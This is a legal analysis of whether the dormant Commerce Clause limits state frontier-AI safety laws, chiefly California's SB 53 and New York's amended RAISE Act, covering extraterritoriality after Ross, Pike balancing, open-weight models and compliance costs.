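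Critics of the AI bills have mostly made weaker versions of this argument. Perault and Ramaswamy made three extraterritoriality claims against the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act: that it could apply to a developer because someone else deployed its model in New York, that its threshold counted training costs incurred anywhere, and that it forced companies to publish information about safety work done in other states. The objection to SB 53's reports on internal use is stronger than any of these, because the reports may concern a model that its developer has never sold in California or anywhere else.

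### Where the line runs after *Ross*

*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, a technology lobbying group, places state laws on a spectrum. A law that regulates conduct inside the state is generally safe from this test, even if it changes what companies do elsewhere. A law that controls the price of sales in other states is generally invalid. The law is unsettled for most of the range between these two.

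| What the state regulates | Position after *Ross* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct inside the state, with side effects elsewhere | Generally safe | The pork sales in *Ross*; AI developed, deployed or sold in the state |
| Conduct outside the state, with significant effects inside it | Unclear, though the effects may justify the law | AI built elsewhere that does significant harm in the state |
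| Conduct outside the state, with little effect inside it | Vulnerable, even if the company does some business in the state | A royalty on art that a state's residents sell elsewhere |
| Prices of sales outside the state | Invalid if the law ties them to in-state prices; one appeals court goes further | The liquor and beer laws; Minnesota's limits on drug prices |

The memo gives the example of a North Dakota law on AI development, which the state justifies by its interest in "safe" AI. If the law covered only applications deployed in North Dakota, the state would have a strong case. But if it covered development everywhere, the state would probably have to show some link between the out-of-state work and North Dakota.

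On Arnold & Porter's reading, a state may be unable to regulate a company's AI work elsewhere if that work has only minimal effects in the state, even if the company has customers or employees there. This reading weakens Senator Wiener's defense of SB 1047, that a state may set terms for companies that do business there. A "doing business" clause in SB 53 would therefore not have settled how much of a covered company's work California can regulate.

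The warning about out-of-state conduct comes from Gorsuch's footnote in *Ross* on *Edgar v. MITE*, the Illinois takeover case. He wrote that some people doubted whether the case was really about the Commerce Clause. They thought it might have tested the limits of a state's territory under the "horizontal separation of powers", the division of authority among the states. Gorsuch did not adopt that view there or say where the limits lie.

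Lawyers have argued about the footnote since. Dynar (2023), in *Extraterritorial state statutes and the emerging horizontal separation of powers doctrine*, found guidance for future lawsuits in the *Ross* opinions. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raised the question of which provision of the Constitution contains this separation of powers. The dispute extends well beyond technology. Joondeph (2024), in *The "Horizontal Separation of Powers" After National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, asks whether a state can try to change private behavior elsewhere because it finds that behavior morally abhorrent. The question is pressing now that states have opposite laws on abortion.

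The limit on regulating conduct in other states may come from the Due Process Clause and the Full Faith and Credit Clause. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, an extract from an article that Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh wrote before *Ross*, says these clauses prevent a state from regulating out-of-state conduct with which it has no "significant contact". In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), for example, the Supreme Court stopped Kansas courts from applying Kansas law to royalty claims over gas leases that had no connection to Kansas. The choice of clause matters in practice because Congress can authorize states to burden interstate commerce but can't authorize them to violate due process.

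### A model that someone else takes to New York

The claim about other people's deployments still applies to the RAISE Act as amended. The scope clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still doesn't specify whose deployment counts. For example, a Washington State lab that licenses its model to a Seattle software company has duties under the act once that company sells a service built on the model to customers in Manhattan.

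New York can reply that the clause requires the model itself to be in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this could help protect the act from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. Even the memo for the American Innovators Network accepts that states have a relatively strong legal basis for regulating AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders, which is close to New York's wording. The state can also argue that a lab licensing its model to companies with national customers knows where the model will go, so it can price the license accordingly and write New York's requirements into its contracts.

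But the RAISE Act differs from Proposition 12 in who bears the legal duty, which makes the comparison less helpful to New York. Proposition 12 forbids businesses to sell noncompliant pork in California, so the duty falls on the seller in California, and a distant farmer is affected through the supply chain. A similar AI law would forbid a hospital in Buffalo to run a frontier model unless the model's developer had published a safety framework. The RAISE Act places the duty on the developer instead, so New York could fine a company whose own conduct took place entirely in Washington.

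*Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025) is the best precedent for a challenger here. Minnesota had limited price increases on certain generic drugs that reached consumers in the state. The limits applied even when manufacturers sold the drugs to wholesalers outside Minnesota, as they often did. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, struck the law down. According to Arnold & Porter, the court rejected the state's argument that *Ross* had overturned the older price cases. It also held that the challengers did not need to show discrimination, because the law controlled the price of transactions wholly outside the state.

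The RAISE Act and the law in *Ellison* each impose a duty on a company at the start of a supply chain because somebody further along brings the product into the state. But the RAISE Act doesn't control anyone's prices, and the Eighth Circuit's reasoning was about prices. Arnold & Porter say a similar claim against an AI law is possible but call its prospects uncertain where the law does not regulate prices. *Ellison* also doesn't bind the courts most likely to hear a challenge. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in a 2013 case about foie gras that the extraterritoriality rule did not apply to a law that neither dictates a product's price nor ties it to prices elsewhere. A federal court in New York could follow *Ellison*, but it would have to extend the decision from prices to safety documents.

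The amendments greatly reduced a developer's legal risk from someone else's deployment. In Perault and Ramaswamy's most serious example, New York stops a Washington developer from releasing an open-weight model because a deployment in New York creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They wrote of "a plaintiff in New York", though only the Attorney General could have brought the case. Such an order would still have kept the model from users in every state. The amended act has no release ban, and its main fines apply only to large frontier developers. It also lets such a developer argue that another person was responsible for a harm, although that argument would not excuse the developer's failure to have a framework.

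Supporters of state AI laws also reply more generally that technology has changed. The Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that a presidential order against state AI laws relies on an outdated picture of the internet. A federal district court relied on the same picture in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), when it struck down a New York law on sexual material online. At the time, publishers had no practical way to tell New York users from anyone else, so obeying New York's law meant changing what people saw in every state.

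According to the essay, companies can now locate their users, verify who they are and switch features on or off by state. It cites as support *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites and acknowledged how much the internet had changed since the Court's early decisions about it. If a company can follow one state's rules for that state's users alone, the rules look less like regulation of people in other states.

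*Paxton* was a free speech case, so applying it to interstate commerce is the essay's own inference. The inference is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, but weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer can't locate or switch off copies people have already downloaded. For that developer, the factual premise of *Pataki* still largely holds. Location tools also help a company only if using them can take it outside a statute's scope, and a lab that blocked Californians would still fall within the wording of SB 53.

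### Costs and revenue counted nationwide

Perault and Ramaswamy also objected that the June 2025 threshold of $100 million in computing costs applied regardless of where the developer had spent the money. A company could cross the threshold without doing anything in New York, and to stay below it, the company would have to change how it trained models in other states.

The amendments removed this threshold. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Governor Hochul secured the change to a revenue test to match California's. A critic could make the same objection to the new tests, because the $500 million in revenue can come from customers anywhere and the 10²⁶ operations can run on computers anywhere.

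The objection was weak in its original form and is no stronger now. A threshold determines which companies have duties. It doesn't set how much a company spends, how it trains or what it charges in Texas. A company might rearrange its business to stay below the threshold, but *Ross* held that practical effects of this kind are not enough to invalidate a state law.

States already use national figures in this way. Connecticut makes electronics manufacturers help pay for a recycling program and calculates each company's bill from its share of the national market. In *Vizio v. Klee* (2018), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected a television maker's argument that the formula regulated sales in other states. New York also has a good reason to count what happens outside its borders. If the threshold counted only training costs in New York, a company could train the world's largest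 model in Texas and sell it to every bank on Wall Street without having any duties under the law.

### Safety work done in Seattle or Austin

The amendments put more weight on disclosure, the subject of Perault and Ramaswamy's remaining claim. They argued that the RAISE Act would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about safety practices that people outside New York had designed and carried out, using data stored elsewhere. That description is accurate, because a framework under the amended act has to cover the company's testing, cybersecurity, internal governance and incident response, wherever the staff who do this work are.

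Companies with customers in many states routinely have to adapt to different state laws, even when they do the work elsewhere. Goldsmith and Volokh, on The Volokh Conspiracy, give the example of McDonald's, which must write different franchise contracts for states with different franchise laws, even if it does most of the drafting at its headquarters. A food company may need different disclaimers on the same cooking oil in different states. If a state could never impose rules that affected work done elsewhere, it could hardly regulate a national company. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork because of the size of a pen in another state, and requiring a seller to describe its out-of-state practices demands less of it.

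Supporters add that these statutes don't set safety standards. A California State Assembly analysis says that SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards for the disclosures. That is right about the content of the disclosures, but SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, as does the amended RAISE Act. If a lab in Austin promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons and then skipped the test, California could seek a fine for a decision made in Texas.

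A state has a good answer to the objection that it is regulating conduct elsewhere when the company sells its model in the state. The company wrote the promise and published it to customers there, among others, and it can change the promise as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Holding the company to that promise is more like enforcing a rule against misleading advertising than enforcing a rule about laboratory work in Texas. The answer is much weaker if the company has no customers in the state.

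California's climate-disclosure laws provide the closest comparison. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Both laws count a company's total revenue, as SB 53 does, but unlike SB 53 they apply only to companies doing business in California. Both also require information about activities outside California. SB 253's definition of direct emissions, which the judge quoted in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (C.D. Cal. 2025), covers sources that a company owns or controls "regardless of location".

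The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in January 2024. They argued, among other things, that the two laws violated the Constitution's limits on extraterritorial regulation. They also relied on the federal Clean Air Act, arguing that California was trying to regulate emissions in other states by making companies report them, according to the Chamber's *Chamber v. Randolph*. AI developers could make a similar complaint about having to report on out-of-state safety work.

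The judge dismissed the extraterritoriality claim against both laws on February 3, 2025. Bledsoe, Buffa and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, explain that he found the claim against SB 253 premature because the California Air Resources Board had not yet written the rules that would require anyone to report. The claim against SB 261 was ready for decision but failed on its merits, because the law applied equally to companies inside and outside California and the plaintiffs had not alleged a significant burden on interstate commerce. The judge gave them 21 days to add facts about the burden. They did not, so the claim was dismissed with prejudice, meaning that they cannot bring it again.

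On this account, the judge rejected the extraterritoriality claim by applying the tests for discrimination and burden, without treating the location of the reported activity as a separate problem. In dismissing the Clean Air Act claim against SB 261, he also distinguished disclosing climate risks from limiting emissions. Both points help the states defend their AI laws against companies that do business with their residents. They are less useful against a company that does no business in California, because neither climate law covered such companies. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling, which came from a single trial judge.

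The case has since continued on First Amendment grounds. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reported that on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 and the part of SB 253 covering indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers. The court let California enforce SB 253's rules on a company's own emissions and on emissions from the energy it buys. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that this was a preliminary ruling on free speech, and that the trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without the blocked part.

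The ruling did not revive the extraterritoriality claim against SB 261. The business groups could still renew their claim against SB 253, and they have a better argument that it is ready for decision now that the November 10, 2026 deadline for companies' first emissions reports has passed.

AI developers will probably take more interest in the free speech ruling. The Ninth Circuit objected to SB 261 partly because it makes companies predict uncertain events and judge how those events should affect their business. A lab could raise the same objection to assessing whether its next model might help someone build a weapon. For a company that objects to disclosure itself, the First Amendment now looks more promising than the dormant Commerce Clause.

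### Internal use without a sale in California

SB 53's requirement to report on internal use is its hardest to defend on territorial grounds. A lab may use a model for research or programming long before releasing it, if it ever does. The people using the model, the computers running it and the staff assessing the risk may all be in Texas. Only the lab's summary of the risks has to reach California, where it goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

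California has to defend this duty as a public safety measure that helps the state learn whether a lab's own work could lead to a disaster. It can't defend the duty as consumer information, because Californians deciding whether to use a lab's products will never read the summaries. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know what is in them.

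Supporters can make a serious argument from this purpose. If a model escaped its developer's control in Texas, it could attack computers in California within minutes, and a biological weapon made with its help could spread there within days. *Ross* expressed most concern about regulation of out-of-state conduct that neither aims at nor produces harmful effects in the regulating state. California could say that it is protecting its residents from an outside danger, and that it asks a Texas lab only for a summary, usually four times a year, and does not tell the lab to stop using the model.

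A challenger would answer that a possible harm isn't yet an effect. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't depend on where the harm would occur, so a risk of mass casualties in Houston counts even if it poses no particular danger to Californians. If a small chance of a nationwide catastrophe were a sufficient link, all fifty states could demand reports from every frontier lab, and a state's territory would no longer limit what it could require of the industry.

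Courts haven't decided whether a risk of this kind counts as a significant in-state effect. California's argument should be stronger for requiring a report than it would have been for SB 1047's ban on most uses of an unreasonably dangerous model. A state with a weak link to a lab could much more easily justify asking the lab about the danger than ordering it to stop work.

California's chances also depend on where the lab does business. A San Francisco company that uses its models at its own offices has no territorial objection. A Texas company that sells one model to Californians and keeps another for internal use is a closer case. Selling to Californians doesn't automatically give the state power over the company's private work in Texas, but the company may well sell them the internal model next. If the Texas company had no customers, staff or other business in California, it would resemble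 the people in *Edgar v. MITE* who had no connection to Illinois, and it would probably have the stronger argument.

*Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) shows that a real link to California may not be enough to let the state regulate a sale elsewhere. A California law required people who resold fine art to pay the artist 5 percent of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. The Ninth Circuit held that California could not require the royalty on a sale in another state merely because the seller lived in California. Arnold & Porter describe the law as covering art by Californians, but it applied to out-of-state sales because of where the seller lived, not the artist. This makes the case more useful to AI companies, because even a San Francisco lab could object to a rule about work it does entirely elsewhere.

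The precedent has weaknesses. The Ninth Circuit relied on a broad statement in *Healy* that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders, and *Ross* has since confined *Healy* to a much narrower rule. The royalty was also a charge on completed private art sales, which pose no danger to Californians when they take place in New York, while SB 53 concerns assessments of catastrophic risk, which could include risks to people in California.

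New York copied the internal-use reports into the amended RAISE Act but avoided most of this problem, because the scope clause applies to each model separately. A Texas lab might sell one model in New York and use a more powerful one only in Texas. The amended act covers the model sold in New York, so the lab would have to report on its internal use of that model. As the clause is worded, it would not have to send New York a summary for the other model, because nobody develops, deploys or operates it in the state. SB 53 requires a summary for both. New York's regulator may therefore learn nothing about the more dangerous model.

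The Harvard Law Review essay claims that existing state AI laws "do not purport to regulate conduct occurring wholly outside the state". This is a fair defense of most such laws, but it applies to SB 53 only if a court reads the statute narrowly.

### Challenging one use of the law

A facial challenge to SB 53 based on the objection to internal-use reports would almost certainly fail. Many of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in California and sell their models there, so most of the statute's applications raise no territorial problem. A similar challenge to the RAISE Act would almost certainly fail too, because that law applies most often to companies that offer their models directly to New Yorkers.

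An as-applied challenge, which would not require a court to invalidate the whole statute, is more promising. The strongest claim would belong to a large frontier developer with no customers, staff or other business in California, but such a company may not exist. A more likely plaintiff is a lab based in another state that sells in California and objects only to reporting on an unreleased model that it uses in its home state. In New York, the natural plaintiff would be a large developer of open-weight models with no contracts or employees there.

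The possibility of a narrow reading also creates a problem for challengers. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, a16z argued both that the bill conflicted with the territorial limits on state power and that it would not regulate developers outside California. If the second point was right, a court would have had no out-of-state regulation to strike down. A company that sues over SB 53 will have to argue that the statute covers its work outside California, while the state has good reason to concede that it doesn't.

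If a challenger won, the damage to SB 53 would probably be small. Its severability clause provides that if a court holds one application of the act invalid, the others remain in force. A judge could excuse a Texas lab from reporting on private work in Texas and leave the same duty in place for a lab in San Francisco. The Ninth Circuit did something similar in *Sam Francis*, when it removed the royalty on sales in other states and kept it for sales in California. The RAISE Act's severability clause protects the act's remaining clauses and sections but does not mention applications. That omission is unlikely to matter much in an as-applied case, because the judge can order the state not to enforce the act against one developer without striking any of its text.

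## Can a developer leave the state, split its product or pass on the cost?

A developer that cannot show that a state is regulating its work elsewhere can still ask for *Pike* balancing, but it must first show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Four justices in *Ross* thought the pork producers had not shown one, partly because farmers could stop selling in California, keep separate pigs for that market or charge more for the pork. a16z argues that many AI developers cannot do any of these things.

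It is unclear how far that reasoning binds lower courts. Arnold & Porter treats it as the Court's own and concludes that a challenger must now show more than ordinary compliance costs. But the Congressional Research Service explains that only four justices joined that part of the opinion. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer interviewed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, said the four-justice view might control anyway. Under the Supreme Court's *Marks* rule, when no opinion has a majority, lower courts follow the narrowest reasoning among the justices who voted for the result.

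Arnold & Porter derive from *Ross* a list of the laws most likely to count as a real burden:

- laws that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state's market;
- laws that it cannot avoid by separating compliant production from the rest, for example because they require one uniform method;
- laws whose costs it cannot pass on to its customers;
- laws that burden a customer in another state substantially more than a customer in the regulating state.

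### Leaving the market

A company that runs its model on its own servers can leave a state fairly easily by refusing to sell there and geofencing, which means blocking users whose internet addresses place them in the state. Where companies can separate markets this way, Arnold & Porter considers a *Pike* claim "relatively unlikely to succeed".

Mezzina gave the example of a California law that required CNN to caption the videos on its website. CNN objected under the Commerce Clause, and the reply was that CNN could detect visitors from California and caption videos only for them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the objection in 2014.

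Goldsmith and Volokh would make the question depend largely on geolocation. Their test, as quoted in a published reply, *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, is whether an online service can reliably and cheaply tell which state a user is in. A service that can do this could apply each state's law to that state's users or shut them out. In *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) argue that *Ross* supports this approach. Their test is only a proposal, but it is consistent with the weight four justices gave to the farmers' choices.

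Some of the best evidence that AI companies can leave a market is in a16z's (2024) letter to Senator Wiener about SB 1047. a16z warned that developers might cut California off, and said that Apple and Meta had recently announced they would withhold AI models from the European Union because of its regulations. The news stories it cited were about a Meta model that handles images as well as text, and Apple features that the company might delay because of an EU law on big technology firms. In a *Pike* case, the state could cite the same examples to show that developers have a choice.

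The comparison is limited because Apple and Meta held back particular products while continuing to do business in Europe, and neither had to move its headquarters. To leave California entirely, a San Francisco lab would have to move its staff and turn away its customers there. Justice Kavanaugh thought the pork producers had little choice but to comply with Proposition 12 because California's market was so large, and a lab could make the same argument about its own customers. But the four justices who relied on the option of leaving did not require it to be painless.

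Leaving the state is a real option only if it also ends the company's legal duties. Under the amended RAISE Act, it does if the lab keeps its model on its own servers and out of New York. SB 53, read literally, would still bind a lab that had left California, which puts it in the first category on Arnold & Porter's list. California therefore has reason, under *Pike* as well as on territorial grounds, to concede that SB 53 does not apply to a company that has left.

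The amended RAISE Act prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but leaves them free to release it elsewhere. William Jay, another of the lawyers in the a16z interview, objected that some of these laws stop a company from deploying a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state, but that objection does not apply to the amended RAISE Act.

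Jay's objection comes closer to fitting SB 53's transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new model, wherever the release happens. But the developer only has to post the report on its own website and doesn't need anyone's approval. Jay himself said that such a burden might not be a huge obstacle if a court were simply weighing burdens against benefits.

### Models that anyone can download

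Geofencing does not work for open-weight models, as Perault and Ramaswamy pointed out in 2025. In *The Evidence Gap* (2026), published less than three weeks after Governor Hochul approved the RAISE amendments, Ramaswamy and Perault argued that one state's disclosure law can burden open-source developers in other states, whether or not they intend to offer their products in the state that passed it.

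A developer that releases an open-weight model has no technical way to keep it out of a particular state. When Meta declined to offer a new Llama model to Europeans, it could not stop somebody from downloading the open weights elsewhere and bringing them in.

Arnold & Porter describes a hypothetical state law that applies whenever people use an AI tool in the state, even if the developer never sold it there and had no control over how it arrived. The developer might then have no way to keep its product out of the state, which would make the law more vulnerable under *Pike*. The RAISE Act's scope clause can work like this for an open-weight model.

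It is much less certain that a court would count this as a burden on commerce. On the four-justice view in *Ross*, publishing the weights may be just a company's preferred way of operating, since the developer could run the model on its own servers instead. Arnold & Porter say a law might survive on this ground even if complying would make the developer's product unviable. They think the developer would have a stronger case if it could show that it had no feasible way to pass on the cost, and perhaps also that it could not switch to a proprietary or advertising-funded product.

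Perault and Ramaswamy reply that open source is more than a favored business model. They note that both the Biden and Trump administrations supported it, and warn that liability in a few states could push developers toward closed models. Federal support for open models is a reason for Congress to protect them, but it does not show that the Constitution already protects them.

The warning about closed models is more serious. The four-justice opinion in *Ross* assumed that if some farmers left California's market, others would supply it. If a law made it too risky for any company to publish a frontier model's weights, no other company would supply them, and users in every state would lose access to them.

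The release bans in SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE could conceivably have had that effect. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them if it later discovers a danger, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Such a developer would therefore have had more trouble than a closed lab in showing that a release was acceptable.

The enacted laws do not put developers in that position, since a company can publish the weights and the required documents on the same day. Their rules on incidents also do not require a developer to monitor copies it cannot see. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or, in New York, learns enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Open-weight developers still have the best argument that they cannot leave New York's market, but the duties they cannot avoid are now mostly paperwork.

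### Pig pens and training runs

A company that stays in the market may still be able to make one product for the regulating state and another for everyone else. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that AI differs from pork in this respect. He accepts that farmers can build new pens to satisfy Californians, but says that training two frontier models, one for the San Francisco Bay Area and one for the rest of the country, would be a billion-dollar undertaking with uncertain results. In his view, labs cannot afford 50 training runs that may each take several months, so any change they make for one state will reach users in all the others.

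Frazier developed the argument with Adam Thierer in a commentary published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government. They say that even the richest labs lack the resources to train a model to two standards. They also argue that models are sensitive to small changes in training, so a model trained to satisfy one state might give people elsewhere slightly different answers. By contrast, they say, a state's rules for a crop do not alter how that crop grows in other states.

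The commentary also compares state AI laws to Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981). The case helps challengers because, as Mezzina explained, trucking companies could drive around Iowa or move their cargo to smaller trucks, and the Court still struck down the law. A state therefore cannot save every law by showing that companies have some way to avoid or adapt to it. But *Kassel* concerned through traffic on highways, an area where the Court has long been stricter with states, and the justices also doubted that Iowa's rule improved safety.

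Frazier's argument is strong against a law that dictates how a company trains its model. If California required developers to leave certain scientific papers out of the training data, a developer would have to train a separate model for California or leave those papers out for everyone. The argument is weaker against a rule about what a finished model does. Developers routinely adjust models after the main training run, and they can apply different filters or settings to the same model for different users. A developer might therefore be able to comply with a state rule on chatbot answers by adding filters for users in that state, without training a second model.

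Of the California bills, SB 1047 came closest to the kind of law Frazier describes. According to the California State Assembly, it would have required reasonable safeguards before release, so a developer might have had to change a model substantially. The release ban, as worded, was not limited to California, so a lab that trained a second model and offered the safer one to Californians and the riskier one to Texans would still have broken the law.

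Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a particular change to any model. SB 53, as reproduced by GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025), requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. The developer need only explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risk, in the California State Assembly's words, so it could apparently comply while admitting that it does little about one of the subjects.

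New York's wording is slightly more demanding. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, so a bare statement that it does nothing about one of them would be riskier than in California. The new AI office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, but its rulemaking section does not mention requiring changes to a model. If the office demanded a specific safeguard under its general power to implement the act, a developer could object that it had gone beyond the statute.

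Both laws could still affect a model indirectly, because they require a large frontier developer to follow its own framework. If a lab's framework promised to train its models to refuse certain questions about viruses, a customer in Ohio would get the refusals too. But the lab would have chosen to make that promise, so the state would not be imposing a standard that requires a separate model for that state.

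Frazier's own conclusions do not rule out laws like these, because he would let states "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts", though he wants the federal government alone to govern frontier development. He and Thierer acknowledge that some AI rules may not alter the product in other states, and they call the enacted California and New York laws more moderate than earlier versions. Their remaining objection is that two states should not set national standards for labs elsewhere. That objection supports federal legislation but does not show that a lab must train a second model.

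### One document for every state

Perault and Ramaswamy make a different argument about separation, which does apply to disclosure laws. They say a company cannot satisfy these statutes with a document covering only its risks in one state, and would probably break the law if it tried.

They read the texts correctly. New York's scope clause may let a developer omit from its framework a model that is never in the state, but neither law lets a developer describe only the risks a model poses within one state.

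This puts the disclosure duties close to Arnold & Porter's category of laws that a company cannot meet with separate production. But a lab writes its framework once, and the cost of writing it does not increase with each customer in Ohio, whereas a pig farmer who cannot tell which cuts will go to California has to pay for more space for every pig. The Ohio customer also gets the same product as before, with a public document about it.

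Developers can also use one document for several purposes, because both states accept a transparency report as part of a larger publication, such as the model cards and system cards that developers already issue for new models. New York copied most of California's requirements, so much of the same text should work in both states. Both legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Some pork producers outside California welcomed Proposition 12, which in *Ross* helped show that the law disfavored certain production methods and not out-of-state producers as such. A court could reason similarly about labs that published frameworks before any state required them.

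### When the product is free

The four justices in *Ross* expected many farmers to recover at least some of their costs by raising prices, and saw no plausible allegation that consumers outside California would have to pay. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI companies often can't recover costs this way because there is "no price to raise", and list free options from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

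Most of these companies also sell subscriptions or charge businesses to use their models, and can recover the cost there. The revenue threshold weakens the argument further, because any company with the heavier duties belongs to a corporate group that sells something. If the model is free and the money comes from an affiliate's advertising business, the developer has no model price to raise. But Arnold & Porter's analysis suggests it would need to explain why it could not charge for the model or fund it with advertisements.

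Perault and Ramaswamy anticipate the reply that giving a product away is just another favored method of business. They answer "Perhaps", but say that a New York statute could then end free access to AI models for every American. They do not estimate how high compliance costs would have to be for that to happen. Such an outcome was easier to imagine under the June 2025 text, which could have stopped a release altogether, than under an act that requires a framework and some reports.

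A challenger might do better by arguing that a developer can pass on the cost, and that it would fall unfairly on customers in other states. If a lab raised its subscription price by the same amount nationwide to pay for California's requirements, those customers would pay most of the increase, since nearly nine in ten Americans live outside California. The pork producers made no plausible allegation of this kind. But the argument would not fit the last category on Arnold & Porter's list, which requires each out-of-state customer to bear a substantially greater burden than each in-state customer. With a uniform price rise, every subscriber would pay the same increase.

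Perault and Ramaswamy say that a start-up forced to build a compliance department may change in size, culture and structure, and that it can't pass these non-financial burdens on to anyone. Arnold & Porter consider it an open question whether the Supreme Court would count non-economic burdens in *Pike* balancing. Roberts's opinion indicates that at least four justices might count them. The value of the argument then depends on whether the laws impose compliance duties on start-ups.

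### Start-ups and the thresholds

a16z says its concern is for "Little Tech", meaning start-ups and open-source developers with few lawyers and little room to raise prices. In 2024 it argued that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would not protect them, because even early-stage AI companies routinely had training costs above that amount. Its evidence was that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and a company can raise that much without spending it all on a single training run.

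The letter's figures on computing power also gave its argument little support. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these came from a small company. The threshold for newly trained models was more than three times higher, and the letter identified no model above it.

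Under the laws California and New York have enacted, a start-up that trains only models below 10²⁶ operations has no duties as a frontier developer. A start-up that makes modest changes to another company's frontier model probably has none either, even though both states add the computing power used for the original training to that used for later changes. Their definition of a frontier developer requires that the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

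A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but is below the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties, and the attorney general's fines do not apply to it in either state. Its transparency report needs only facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, not the summaries of risk assessments that a large developer must include.

a16z has a better point about the future. Its 2024 letter cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations will therefore catch more companies over time, including some with little revenue. The California Legislature stated in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it added that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed.

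For now, the small company that best fits a16z's description is a start-up that trains a model above the threshold, publishes the weights and earns almost nothing. It cannot keep the model out of New York, and it has no price it could raise to cover the cost of complying. But it would only have to publish the short report and tell the state about any serious incident it learned of, which is a weak basis for claiming a substantial burden on interstate commerce. An open-weight developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have a somewhat better claim because it must also provide the framework and the risk summaries, but it would find it harder to persuade a judge that it could not afford to.

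## Weighing the cost to interstate commerce against local safety benefits

A developer that showed a substantial burden on interstate commerce would still have to persuade a court that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit to the state. In its 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, a16z called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", but like almost everyone else in the debate, it put no dollar figure on either.

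### What compliance would cost

Neither the states nor the industry appears to have published an estimate of what a developer would spend to comply with SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the figures that exist measure other things.

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, predicted that SB 1047 would cause substantial parts of the state's AI industry to close or move away. The firm found the loss difficult to quantify and instead described what California had at stake, including 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in yearly wages in physical, engineering and life sciences research. Because that sector is so broad, many of its employers have nothing to do with AI.

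Even a reliable count of jobs leaving California would not settle a *Pike* case, because a lab that moves from San Francisco to Austin can keep selling to the same customers. California would lose tax revenue, but interstate commerce might lose very little. Heavy in-state costs can even help a state defend its law in court. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's ban on selling milk in plastic throwaway containers and treated the harm to major in-state businesses as a safeguard against legislative abuse.

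The venture capital industry's trade group, NVCA (2024), wrote that SB 1047 would add burdens "without proportional safety benefits". Its figures were also for the size of the industry, such as the $159 billion that California AI start-ups had raised since 2020. In part of its letter, NVCA criticized a duty to rule out "hazardous capability" that came from an earlier draft of the bill. In 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy cited an official cost estimate of possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it was for AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions, and covered only local government agencies in California. They gave no comparable estimate for the RAISE Act.

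The state's own costs under SB 53 fall on California's taxpayers and do not burden interstate commerce. According to a Senate floor analysis reproduced by GovBuddy, California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff positions. Another agency estimated that planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, would cost $2.5 million. The Department of Justice seems to have made its estimate before the final amendments, because it budgeted for reviewing incident reports, a job the enacted law gives to the Office of Emergency Services.

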